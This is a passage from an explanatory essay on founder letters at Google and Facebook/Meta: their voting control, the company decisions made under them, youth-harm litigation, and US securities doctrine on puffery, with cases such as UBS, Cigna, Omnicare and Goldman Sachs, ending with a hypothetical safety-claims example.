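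This was a better legal argument than any shareholder had. Google could discipline employees for breaking the code, so they had some basis for claiming that it owed them something in return. But no court ruled on it. Style Magazine's *Google settles with 6 engineers who alleged they faced retaliation for organizing* reported that Google settled the suit in March 2022, together with a case before the National Labor Relations Board, on undisclosed terms. Google denied retaliating. The labor case had already gone to trial and probably put more pressure on the company than the motto did. Waldman told Vice that she wished they could have made Google change its policies.

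Stockholders had used the slogan in much the same way in a derivative suit over Alphabet's handling of sexual misconduct, citing it as part of the good reputation that the directors had allegedly put at risk. That case also settled, in 2020. Investors who sued over a data leak at the social network Google+ relied mainly on the company's risk disclosures.

### Freedom or license

One generous reading is that the letter and the founders' votes left Google free to act on principle. No hedge fund could threaten Page and Brin with a board fight for leaving China, and they had warned buyers in 2004 that they might make such a decision. A less generous reading is that they had arranged to do whatever they liked. Fortune (2014) read the letter as telling shareholders that Google belonged to its founders and that buying the stock would not give anyone a voice. The founders' votes protected both the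 decision to censor in 2006 and the decision to stop in 2010. Page and Brin invoked the 2004 structure again in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* when they proposed a class of shares with no votes.

Google's exit from China doesn't show whether the letter changed the company's behavior, because the founders did what at least one of them already wanted to do. They may not even have needed their extra votes, since directors of an ordinary company can leave a market that brings in 2% of revenue, and investors seldom revolt over it. As with Larkfield, the useful evidence would be minutes showing that someone who preferred to stay gave way because of the letter, or similar companies that had no such letter and stayed. Drummond wrote that the hackers had attacked at least twenty other large companies, and none of them made a comparable exit. Microsoft kept running a censored search engine in China.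 But GoDaddy, which had no famous letter, stopped registering Chinese domain names that March rather than collect more personal data for the authorities.

Maven is better evidence because the managers' position conflicted with the motto. Employees at Microsoft and Amazon also protested government contracts in 2018, over immigration enforcement and facial recognition, but their companies kept the work. Google's different response may be due to the motto, the kind of people it had attracted to Google, or just the small size of the contract. If the motto was the reason, it constrained Google through its employees, who could resign, rather than its shareholders.

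Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, ending in 2025. Page and Brin had given up their executive jobs in December 2019 but kept their board seats and about 51% of the votes. They could have replaced the directors to save the pledge, but neither objected in public.

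## A social mission under one founder's control: Facebook's 2012 letter

Page and Brin shared control of Google with each other and, at first, with other insiders. Mark Zuckerberg alone controlled a majority of Facebook's votes when the company went public in May 2012, so its record shows more clearly what one founder does when investors cannot stop him. Since then, Zuckerberg has accepted lower profits several times, mostly to pay for technology he wanted to build. The company, renamed Meta in 2021, has given up money for its users' welfare less often, and usually under pressure from governments or courts.

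### What Zuckerberg told investors

Zuckerberg's letter appears on page 79 of Facebook's *Amendment No. 4 to Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012). He wrote that Facebook had a social mission, to make the world more open and connected, and "was not originally created to be a company." He hoped that more sharing would strengthen people's relationships, reward businesses for better products and make governments more responsive.

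The letter's best-known sentence is "we don't build services to make money; we make money to build better services." Zuckerberg believed this should suit investors, because focusing on the mission would create the most value for shareholders over the long term, and building a strong and valuable company was the best way to achieve the mission. Like Bezos, he was asking for patience. The closest thing to a promise in the letter is also addressed to investors. Zuckerberg had told employees and early backers that he would work hard to make their shares worth a lot, and he now made "a similar commitment" to new investors.

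He made no such commitment to users. Fortune (2012) counted 41 uses of the word "people" in the letter and one mention of advertising, which brought in 85% of Facebook's revenue in 2011. The words "privacy", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the letter, although the full original filing mentioned privacy 35 times, according to IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals. Zuckerberg came closest to the subject when he wrote that giving people control over what they share was a fundamental principle. Otherwise he assumed that more sharing was good for them.

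### The Hacker Way

Much of the letter describes how Facebook made its products, which Zuckerberg called "the Hacker Way". Engineers released something quickly, learned from how people used it and revised it. Their testing system could try thousands of versions of the site at once. The slogan "Done is better than perfect" was on the company's walls. Zuckerberg also quoted the company's saying "Move fast and break things", explaining that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly.

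This approach works well when a mistake does little harm and shows up quickly, as a badly placed button does. Damage to a teenager's mental health may take years to show up, and a test that counts clicks could easily record it as a success. A later release also can't recover personal data that has already gone to an outsider. Zuckerberg warned investors at some length about the danger of being too slow but didn't mention the danger of releasing something whose harm appears late or can't be undone.

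In its risk factors, Facebook described moving quickly as a danger to the business, warning that it might lead to "unintended outcomes or decisions that are poorly received by users", who might then leave. In the same passage, the company told investors that it put user engagement ahead of short-term financial results. It said it often made product decisions that might reduce revenue for a time if it believed they would improve users' overall experience and thereby its long-term financial performance.

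Engagement means how often and how intensively people use the site. Elsewhere in the risk factors, Facebook warned that a fall in engagement, including time spent on the site, could reduce its advertising revenue. Putting engagement first therefore largely meant favoring later advertising revenue over earlier revenue. The policy would not have led Facebook to accept a loss for the sake of someone who would be better off using the site less.

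The warnings about data were more specific. Facebook told investors that outside developers might misuse users' information. It also disclosed a 20-year settlement it reached in 2011 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, over its privacy practices, and said that violating such a settlement could bring substantial fines. Developers later did misuse users' information, and Facebook paid a substantial fine for violating the settlement.

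### Zuckerberg's votes

Page and Brin had defended their ten-vote shares in their letter, but Zuckerberg's letter did not mention his, which the prospectus described elsewhere. Facebook (2012) announced that it and its existing holders were selling 421 million Class A shares, with one vote each, at $38. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *It Is Finally Here… Facebook Formally Prices Its IPO! (FB)* (2012), the ten-vote Class B shares would carry 95.9% of the votes after the offering. Zuckerberg would control about 55.8% of all votes, some through agreements that let him vote other people's shares.

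Facebook warned buyers that its voting structure would "limit or preclude" their influence for the foreseeable future. Because Zuckerberg held most of the votes, the stock exchange's rules did not require a majority of independent directors, and the board chose not to have an independent nominating process. As a director, Zuckerberg owed stockholders a fiduciary duty, but as a stockholder he could vote in his own interests. If he died, his shares would go to whomever he had chosen.

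As at Google, the founder's share of the votes could grow as other insiders sold, because Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when sold. Facebook reported that Class B holders had 75.4% of the votes at the time of a second share sale in December 2013. Zuckerberg's own share of the votes had risen to about 61% by 2025, though he owned only about an eighth of the stock. In April 2016, Facebook proposed a class of nonvoting shares that would have let him sell stock without losing control (Facebook, 2016), but it dropped the plan the next year after stockholders sued.

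### The turn to mobile advertising

Facebook's first problem as a public company was making money from phones. In March 2012, 488 million of its 901 million monthly users accessed it on a mobile device at least some of the time, but it earned almost nothing from that use. Facebook disclosed this in its risk factors, in a passage that NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio, singled out as fascinating. By early September the shares had lost more than half their value.

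Zuckerberg reorganized the company around mobile products and put advertisements in the main feed on users' phones. Mobile advertising rose from 14% of advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2012 to 53% in the last quarter of 2013, and the stock returned to its offering price in August 2013.

Facebook's move to show ads on phones is little evidence for or against the letter's claim that the company made money only to build better services, because it didn't have to choose between mission and profit for long. Facebook had held back from showing these ads, which fits the claim, but it dropped that restraint quickly once growth depended on them.

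### Reality Labs and artificial intelligence

The choice was much starker in virtual reality. Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014. In October 2021 Zuckerberg renamed the company Meta, after the "metaverse", a set of shared virtual worlds that he expected to succeed the mobile internet. Meta reports results for its headsets, smart glasses and related research separately, under Reality Labs, so investors can see what the project has cost them.

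| Year | Reality Labs' operating loss ($ billion) | Meta's operating income, after that loss ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.5 | 24.0 | 15.7 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 32.7 | 15.7 |
| 2021 | 10.2 | 46.8 | 19.2 |
| 2022 | 13.7 | 28.9 | 32.0 |
| 2023 | 16.1 | 46.8 | 28.1 |
| 2024 | 17.7 | 69.4 | 39.2 |
| 2025 | 19.2 | 83.3 | 72.2 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 18–19 | No figure | 135–145 |

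Meta's Reality Labs division lost $88 billion through 2025. In 2022 its losses reduced Meta's profit by almost a third. That October Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta stock, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta said Reality Labs would lose significantly more in 2023, and Meta's shares fell about a quarter in a day. Zuckerberg told investors that those who were patient would eventually be rewarded.

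Zuckerberg then gave Altimeter half of what it wanted. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs over the following months, and its share price nearly tripled in 2023, but Reality Labs' losses kept growing for three more years. Altimeter, like TCI at Alphabet, had no realistic way to win a shareholder vote.

Zuckerberg is now shifting Meta's investment from one of his projects, Reality Labs, to another, AI, and the company plans to create a new class of stock to help pay for it (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Reality Labs lost $4.1 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta expects it to lose about $15 billion in 2027, according to 杨 (2026) in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, published by the Chinese news site DoNews.

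Meta's AI budget is far larger. Its shares fell in October 2025, when investors first responded to the planned spending (The Republic, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). Morningstar's analysts called Reality Labs a "scarring" misallocation of capital and thought it had made investors doubt Zuckerberg's judgment about AI too, though they considered the shares undervalued. By October 2026, Meta had raised its forecast for that year's capital spending from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. Free cash flow fell to negative $2.1 billion in the third quarter, from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Yet the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, probably because revenue had grown by 26%.

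### Security spending in 2018

On November 1, 2017, Zuckerberg gave his clearest warning that protecting users would cost investors money. Facebook's general counsel was testifying to Congress that week about Russian propaganda on the site. Zuckerberg told investors that he had ordered so much spending on security that it would significantly affect profits, and that protecting the community mattered more than maximizing them. The company planned to double the number of people working on safety and security to 20,000 and expected total expenses to rise 45% to 60% in 2018. The shares fell only about 2% the next day.

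In January 2018 he also announced that the News Feed would favor posts from friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. Facebook announced that changes it had already made, such as showing fewer viral videos, had reduced time spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

The market reacted more strongly in July 2018, when Facebook forecast slower revenue growth and said its operating margin would fall to the mid-30s within a few years. The shares lost 19% in a day, or about $119 billion, then the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. Zuckerberg reminded investors that he had warned them about the security spending. But Facebook also blamed exchange rates, new privacy choices for users and a video format that earned less from advertising, so the spending accounts for only part of the fall.

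Facebook's margin fell from 50% in 2017 to 45% in 2018, while its net income rose by 39%. The company spent more on protecting users than it otherwise would have and still had its most profitable year to date. Zuckerberg's warning is the best evidence that he would accept lower profit for users' sake, but it is hard to know how much of the spending he would have approved without scrutiny from Congress.

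### Cambridge Analytica and the FTC

A researcher built a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people installed, and Facebook's rules at the time let it collect data about their friends too. He passed data on as many as 87 million people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but did not tell the affected users until newspapers published the story in March 2018.

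This misuse of user data was close to what the 2012 prospectus had warned of. Facebook had also failed to uphold the one principle in Zuckerberg's letter that protected users, control over what they share. Investors sued as well, over later risk factors that described such misuse as something that might happen. In July 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the 2011 settlement by deceiving users about their control over their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, to form a privacy committee of independent directors, and to have Zuckerberg personally certify its compliance. Two of the five commissioners thought the terms were too weak, and Facebook's shares had risen when news of the amount leaked.

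On October 21, 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the same scandal, five times the federal penalty, after a jury found more than 43 million violations. Gerut reported that Meta plans to appeal.

In a derivative suit that began in 2018 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, stockholders tried to make Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and several directors reimburse Meta for more than $8 billion in penalties and legal costs. They argued that the defendants had knowingly let the company violate its agreement with the FTC, and that the board had overpaid the FTC to keep Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants denied the claims. They said that Facebook had hired outside consultants to check its compliance and that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the company.

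The trial opened on July 16, 2025, before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, without a jury. A privacy expert and Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified that day. The parties settled the next morning, before Zuckerberg or Sandberg had to testify. In November they disclosed the amount as $190 million, which is large for a suit of this type but less than 3% of what the stockholders had sought. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the directors had neglected users' privacy. The stockholders had based their case on the company's binding agreement with the FTC and did not need the founder's letter.

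### Instagram and teenagers

Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app, in April 2012, while its own offering was still under review. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. In one, researchers reported that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Facebook replied that the newspaper had taken the research out of context. It said that on 11 of 12 problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, the girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it hurt.

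The same documents show that employees had warned that the 2018 News Feed change rewarded angry posts, because those drew the most comments. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg resisted some of the proposed fixes because he feared that people would interact less. That choice follows from the 2012 prospectus, in which Facebook put engagement ahead of short-term revenue and did not rank any other goal above it.

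The Massachusetts attorney general later alleged in a complaint that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg in August 2021 for more staff to work on users' well-being, and that Zuckerberg left the request unanswered for months. In 2021, Meta spent about $45 billion buying back its own shares and lost $10 billion in Reality Labs.

Zuckerberg defended the company before the Senate in January 2024, saying that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had spent more than $20 billion on them since 2016, including about $5 billion in 2023. He has also argued that making people angry would be bad business, because advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside upsetting material. Meta introduced separate accounts for teenagers in 2024, with stricter limits on messages and content.

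Meta's critics reply that total spending doesn't show whether anyone is safer. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the Senate in 2023 that an internal survey had found that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that some former employees and child-safety experts consider the teen features largely cosmetic. By Meta's own figures, its virtual-reality division, Reality Labs, lost about three times as much in 2023 as the company spent on safety and security. Zuckerberg also undid part of the safety work in January 2025, when he ended Meta's fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on speech, conceding that the company would catch less harmful material. He defended the change as a return to giving people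 a voice, which had been one of the aims in his 2012 letter.

### The trials of 2026

A New Mexico jury ruled against Meta in March 2026, and a Los Angeles jury did the same the next day, finding that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and Meta appealed in July (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August the New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (Newsday, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

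Meta settled other cases. It settled with a Kentucky school district in May, a week after Snap, YouTube and TikTok did, according to Claims Journal (2026), which cited an estimate that similar suits could in theory cost the industry almost $400 billion. In August, a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states. The states put the amount at $17 billion over ten years, and Meta put it at $18 billion. In October, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff mid-trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

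In the settlement with the states, Meta accepted restrictions that Zuckerberg had not offered in his letter. It agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and let an independent auditor check the results. These measures are designed to reduce engagement. Meta said it wanted to set a new industry standard, but it agreed to the measures only after the trial had begun. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the deal left the company's data practices alone, and noted that thousands of suits by families and school districts would continue.

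Meta also made 30% of the money depend on its competitors. Ortutay and Chan reported that the states will receive that share, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay the same amount. The condition gives the states a reason to pursue rivals that might gain users if only Meta restricted its product.

Meta had warned investors that the coming youth trials might "ultimately result in a material loss", as Newsday reported in October 2025, and Meta (2026) repeated the warning in July. The states' settlement led to a $9.9 billion charge in the third quarter, which helped reduce Meta's operating margin to 20%, from 40% a year earlier, according to Meta (2026). The full $18 billion, spread over a decade, is about equal to Reality Labs' annual loss.

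### What a reader could have predicted in 2012

A careful reader of the prospectus could have predicted that Zuckerberg would spend heavily on things he wanted to build, because he had praised bold risks and nobody could outvote him. The letter would not have helped anyone guess that the money would go to headsets. His voting control was a better guide to his spending than his stated mission. It is hard to imagine the directors of an ordinary company letting a division lose more than $10 billion a year for five years while large stockholders objected. The AI spending is weaker evidence of his influence, because Microsoft has no controlling founder and is spending on a similar scale.

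The same reader would have had little reason to expect Facebook to make sacrifices for users' welfare. Zuckerberg treated what was good for users and what kept them on the site as nearly the same thing, so he didn't need to tell investors which he would choose if they conflicted. The security spending of 2018 and the cut in viral videos are partial exceptions.

Investors don't deserve much of the blame for how rare such decisions were. Zuckerberg's votes would have protected him just as well if he had limited teenagers' time on Instagram in 2019, and doing so would probably have cost far less than Reality Labs. The letter isn't the main cause either. TikTok, Snap and YouTube faced many of the same accusations without having published anything like the Hacker Way, and all of them sell advertising against the time people spend watching.

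## When a mission statement is too vague to sue over

Stockholders have sued Google and Facebook many times, but they have seldom based a claim on the founders' letters. They have usually relied on something more concrete, such as a settlement with a regulator or a risk factor. That choice is realistic because American courts treat most statements about a company's values as puffery and often dismiss claims based on them before the company has to produce any documents.

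### Why vague statements don't count

The doctrine follows from the rule that an investor can sue over a false statement only if it was material. The Supreme Court defined that term in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a case about what shareholders should have been told before voting on a merger. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), a case about a company that had denied holding merger talks, the Court extended the test to people buying and selling shares. The fact must significantly change the "total mix" of information available to them.

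A jury normally decides whether a statement is material. A judge can dismiss a statement as immaterial only if it is so obviously unimportant that reasonable people could not disagree. Courts have found many statements about integrity immaterial on this ground. The argument is roughly that a statement helps an investor estimate a company's earnings and its risk of getting into trouble only if a well-run company is more likely to make it than a badly run one. But any company can say it values integrity, and nearly all do, including some whose executives later go to prison. On this view, a reasonable investor learns nothing from the statement and would not pay more for the shares because of it.

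The obvious objection is that companies would have little reason to publish such statements if nobody relied on them. Paul Crotty, a federal trial judge in New York, raised a version of this objection in 2012, when the bank Goldman Sachs argued that its claims of honesty and integrity were puffery. Courthouse News reported that he called the argument "Orwellian" and wrote that if Goldman was right, "the world of finance may be in more trouble than we recognize."

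Companies have some good reasons to publish such statements even if investors ignore them. They also write for employees and customers, and stock exchanges require them to have a code of conduct. But the argument for the doctrine has a gap. The fact that every bank claims to put its clients first shows only that the claim doesn't raise a bank's share price. Investors who take the claim for granted might still sell if a bank admitted that its clients sometimes came second. A statement can therefore matter by keeping investors from worrying, even if they don't remember reading it.

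Founder letters fit the argument less well than ethics codes do. Hardly any company tells investors that it may give up money to do good, so Page and Brin's sentence distinguished Google from other companies. The sentence would still be weak in court because it gave no amount, occasion or date, so an investor could not name a decision that would have proved it false.

### Ethics codes and promises to obey the law

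The leading case involves UBS, a Swiss bank whose employees were helping Americans evade taxes. In June 2008 UBS sold new shares to its stockholders, using offering materials that described high ethical standards and compliance with the law. In February 2009 it admitted taking part in a conspiracy to defraud the US tax authorities and paid $780 million. A pension fund sued under Sections 11 and 12(a)(2), which do not require proof of intent.

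The fund lost in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Judge José Cabranes held in *City of Pontiac Policemen's & Firemen's Retirement System v. UBS AG* (2014) that general statements about reputation, integrity and ethics are "too general to cause a reasonable investor to rely upon them." He thought this was especially clear because UBS had used qualifiers such as "aims to," "wants to" and "should." The fund argued that UBS had known the statements were false, but Cabranes replied that this did not make them any less general.

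The doctrine protects a company that lies about its values as fully as one that fails to live up to them. That is the hardest part of the doctrine to accept, but it is consistent, because if a reasonable investor ignores a statement, whether the speaker believed it makes no difference to that investor.

Other investors in the case complained about UBS's mortgage holdings. The bank had called avoiding concentrated risks a "key pillar" of its strategy while it built up a $100 billion portfolio of mortgage-related assets, which it later wrote down by $48 billion. The investors argued that a key pillar must be important. Cabranes answered that importance is not the same as materiality. To be material, a statement must be one that an investor could read as a guarantee of "some concrete fact or outcome", and the portfolio had not exceeded any limit UBS had stated.

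Cigna, a health insurer, won a similar case five years later. In 2012 it had paid $3.8 billion for HealthSpring, which insured people under the federal Medicare program. Cigna told investors in its annual report for 2013 that it had "established policies and procedures to comply with applicable requirements" and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. Its executives wrote in an ethics pamphlet of "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do." Regulators sent Cigna more than 75 violation notices from April 2014 through December 2015, and in January 2016 they barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers.

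In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Cabranes called the pamphlet "a textbook example of 'puffery.'" The annual reports were a closer call because they described things Cigna had done. But he considered the descriptions generic and noted that Cigna had put them beside warnings that the rules were numerous and complex. A reader would have concluded that the company was trying to comply but was unsure it would succeed.

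In Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard (2017), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, reached the same result for a code of conduct. Hewlett-Packard had strengthened its code after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators used deception to get directors' and reporters' phone records. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, promoted the new code and urged employees to build trust in everything they did. He resigned in 2010, after the company found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports that hid his relationship with a contractor. The court called the code "inherently aspirational". It also worried that if violating a code made the code fraudulent, almost any corporate wrongdoing would become securities fraud, and companies would be liable for publishing codes that regulators want them to have.

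### When safety claims were specific enough

In the Cigna opinion, Cabranes contrasted Cigna's statements with a passage from the prospectus of JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar had told buyers that it had installed pollution equipment at its plants, that environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day, and that the authorities had not fined it for violations as of the end of 2009. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to stop pollution when the company sold them the shares. The Second Circuit let their suit proceed in 2014. Each detail might have been true, but together they gave readers reason to think the problem was under control.

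Courts have drawn the same distinction in cases about fatal accidents. An explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey had often told investors that safety came first, and cited its rate of injuries that kept miners off work. Investors alleged that the published rates were too low, and federal investigators found that the company had left hazards out of the official record of its mine inspections. In 2012 Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the investors' suit, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. A suit over the safety slogan alone would probably have failed, but Massey had repeatedly backed the slogan with a specific injury rate.

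Two weeks after the Massey explosion, 11 workers died on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for the oil company BP. BP had been telling investors about its progress on safety since an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. Judge Keith Ellison dismissed claims over many of these statements as too vague, but he allowed claims over some specific ones, including descriptions of a new safety management system. Investors said BP had implied the system covered all its operations, when it left out contractor-owned rigs like the Deepwater Horizon. But the courts later refused to let those who had bought before the explosion sue as a class, because the investors had no acceptable way to measure everyone's losses together. BP's $175 million settlement in 2016 went to people who had bought after the explosion, when BP was understating the size of the spill.

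The Brazilian mining company Vale had two dam disasters. The first, in 2015, killed 19 people at a dam that Vale co-owned, and Vale paid $25 million to settle with investors. The second, at Brumadinho in January 2019, killed 270. Vale had told investors that auditors had certified its dams as stable. The SEC sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had obtained some of the certificates by deceiving or pressuring the auditors, and Vale settled for $55.9 million without admitting the charges. The certificates were more useful to the SEC than an expression of sorrow after the first disaster would have been, because whether they had been issued honestly was a question of fact.

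Signet, which owns the Kay and Jared jewelry chains, is the hardest case to reconcile with the others, because it involved an ordinary code of conduct. According to A&O Shearman's *Southern District of New York Denies Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, the code stated that the company made employment decisions solely on merit and was committed to a workplace free of harassment. Women who worked there had accused managers of widespread harassment and discrimination. Signet argued that the code was puffery, and tried again after the Cigna ruling, but Judge Colleen McMahon rejected the argument both times. The word "solely" left little room for interpretation, and the alleged conduct was the direct opposite of what the code described.

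Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen, of the law firm Cooley, reported that suits over codes of conduct had increased since the Cigna decision, and that some courts had accepted claims over language most lawyers would have considered textbook puffery. They cited Signet's $240 million settlement, but the claims over its code account for only part of that sum, because the same investors also accused Signet of hiding bad loans it had made to customers.

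Regulators and courts have treated claims about artificial intelligence in much the same way. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its AI product eliminated human order-taking, although most orders still needed a person's help. That month a federal judge in New York also let buyers in the IPO of GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, sue over its prospectus's description of AI in its logistics. Investors can check whether a product uses AI and how often a person has to step in. A claim to develop AI "responsibly" is harder to check, which makes it closer to UBS's statements about its integrity.

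### Statements of belief

Companies can also protect themselves by writing "we believe". Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds sued under Section 11. They argued that because the section requires no proof of intent, Omnicare was liable if its belief turned out to be wrong.

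In the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan rejected the argument that an honest opinion is an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves mistaken. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that, under the decision, a company can still be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out material facts about what it knew or how it had looked into the matter, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Investors can also sue over a false statement of fact within an opinion, as when a company says it believes its televisions are the sharpest because it owns a patent that it doesn't own.

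Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful, without disclosing that it never consulted a lawyer or that its lawyers advised otherwise. That omission could make the statement misleading. She added that an opinion isn't misleading just because someone disagreed with it. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company wouldn't have to disclose the doubts.

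This matters for a mission-driven company because many of its most important statements are judgments, such as that a product is safe enough to sell. If its safety staff had unanimously advised against the sale, "we believe it is safe" could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. If the staff had been divided, the company would probably win the suit. The opinion must also be about something definite, so "we believe in doing the right thing" would still be puffery.

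### Whether generic statements move the share price

Goldman Sachs and its stockholders spent more than a decade arguing over whether a vague statement can affect a share price. Goldman had told investors that "our clients' interests always come first" and that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business." In its risk factors, it said it had "extensive procedures and controls that are designed to identify and address conflicts of interest." On April 16, 2010, the SEC accused Goldman of fraud over Abacus, a mortgage investment it had sold in 2007. Goldman had not told buyers that a hedge fund betting against Abacus had helped choose its assets. The bank's shares dropped 12.8%, from $184.27 to $160.70, and fell again after two later reports of investigations. Goldman paid the SEC $550 million. The stockholders estimated their losses at more than $13 billion.

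In *Richman v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc*, Judge Crotty (2012) let most of the case proceed despite Goldman's argument that its statements were puffery. Goldman asked him to reconsider after the UBS decision, but according to Steptoe's *Three New Second Circuit Opinions on Puffery Do Not Merit Reconsideration*, he found UBS's statements more open-ended and subjective than Goldman's. It is hard to see much difference between UBS's statements about its ethical standards and Goldman's about its integrity, and judges who agree on the doctrine can still disagree about which statements it covers.

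The stockholders then needed permission to sue as a class, since few could afford to sue alone. Rule 10b-5 requires each investor to have relied on the false statement. Under Basic v. Levinson, a court can presume reliance for a widely traded stock, on the theory that the market price reflects all important public information and investors rely on that price. A company can defeat the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

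Goldman's reassuring statements did not raise its share price when it made them. The stockholders argued that the statements had instead kept the price from falling, and that the 2010 drop showed by how much. Economists and lawyers call this theory inflation maintenance.

In *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no position on the validity of the theory that a false statement can keep a share price inflated. She wrote that a later price drop is weaker evidence that the price had been inflated when the original statement was generic and the later news was specific. Her example, which SCOTUSblog quotes, was a company that says it has faith in its business model and later misses its earnings forecast. The bad news would lower the share price without showing that the earlier statement had held it up. Courts must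 therefore consider how generic a statement was before they certify a class.

Crotty certified the class for the third time, but the Second Circuit reversed him in *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc* (2023). Judge Richard Wesley's opinion compared two hypothetical carmakers whose best-selling models turn out to have failed crash tests. One had announced that its car passed every safety test, which the news directly contradicts. The other had said that it strives to make its cars safe and has an elaborate testing protocol, but that the task is hard. Both companies' shares might fall by the same amount, but the news doesn't show that the second carmaker had no protocol or wasn't trying.

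Crotty had asked how the market would have reacted if Goldman had disclosed the details of its misconduct, which would obviously have lowered the price. Wesley, writing for the Second Circuit, held that a court must instead compare the original statement with a truthful one that is about as generic. The court should ask whether the price would have fallen if Goldman had admitted in general terms that it sometimes handled conflicts badly. Goldman's expert had read 880 analysts' reports from the period, and none of them mentioned the passage on conflicts. The stockholders found plenty of commentary on Goldman's reputation, but little evidence that anyone had based their view of it on Goldman's risk factors.

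This is good evidence that analysts did not cite the passage, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because analysts rarely mention a reassurance they take for granted. Wesley's substitute is also hard to test, since banks do not publish vague confessions and so no one can observe how the market would respond to one. Goldman had the burden of proof, and the court treated the analysts' silence as enough to meet it.

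Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the firm that represented Goldman, called the ruling an important roadmap for companies facing such suits. The ruling matters less for a founder letter in a prospectus, because buyers suing under Section 11 usually don't have to prove reliance. They can therefore avoid the dispute over class-wide price impact if they sue within that section's time limit. They would still have to show that the letter contained a false statement of material fact.

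### Five versions of "we put safety first"

Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of household chemicals, goes public without telling investors that it ships about one new product in ten before an outside laboratory has finished testing it, or that its head of testing has warned the board in writing that this is dangerous. A year after the IPO, one of those products injures customers and the shares fall from $50 to $35. People who bought the shares sue under Section 11. Their chances depend heavily on which of these sentences Larkfield put in its prospectus.

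| Sentence in the prospectus | Likely result in court |
|---|---|
| 1. "We put safety first." | Dismissed as puffery |
| 2. "We aim to put safety ahead of sales, though testing is complex and we may not always succeed." | Dismissed, with even less difficulty |
| 3. "We believe our testing keeps dangerous products off the market." | Uncertain; the board's written warning gives the buyers a good argument |
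| 4. "An outside laboratory finishes testing every new product before we ship it." | Probably goes to trial or settles |
| 5. "By December 31 of next year, an outside laboratory will have retested every product we sell, and we will publish the results." | Depends on what Larkfield planned when it wrote the sentence |

The first sentence is false in any ordinary sense, since Larkfield was putting sales first at least a tenth of the time. A lawsuit over it would still fail for the same reason the one against UBS did, even with proof that the directors knew it was false. The second sentence gives a reader slightly more information and is safer for Larkfield, because "aim to" and the admission of difficulty make it sound cautious.

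The buyers would use Omnicare to challenge the third statement, arguing that a reader would expect the head of testing to support such a belief. Larkfield would answer that every company has internal disagreements. The result might depend on whether the head of testing was alone in objecting.

The fourth sentence was false on the day the registration statement took effect, so Larkfield could owe buyers as much as the full $15 a share.

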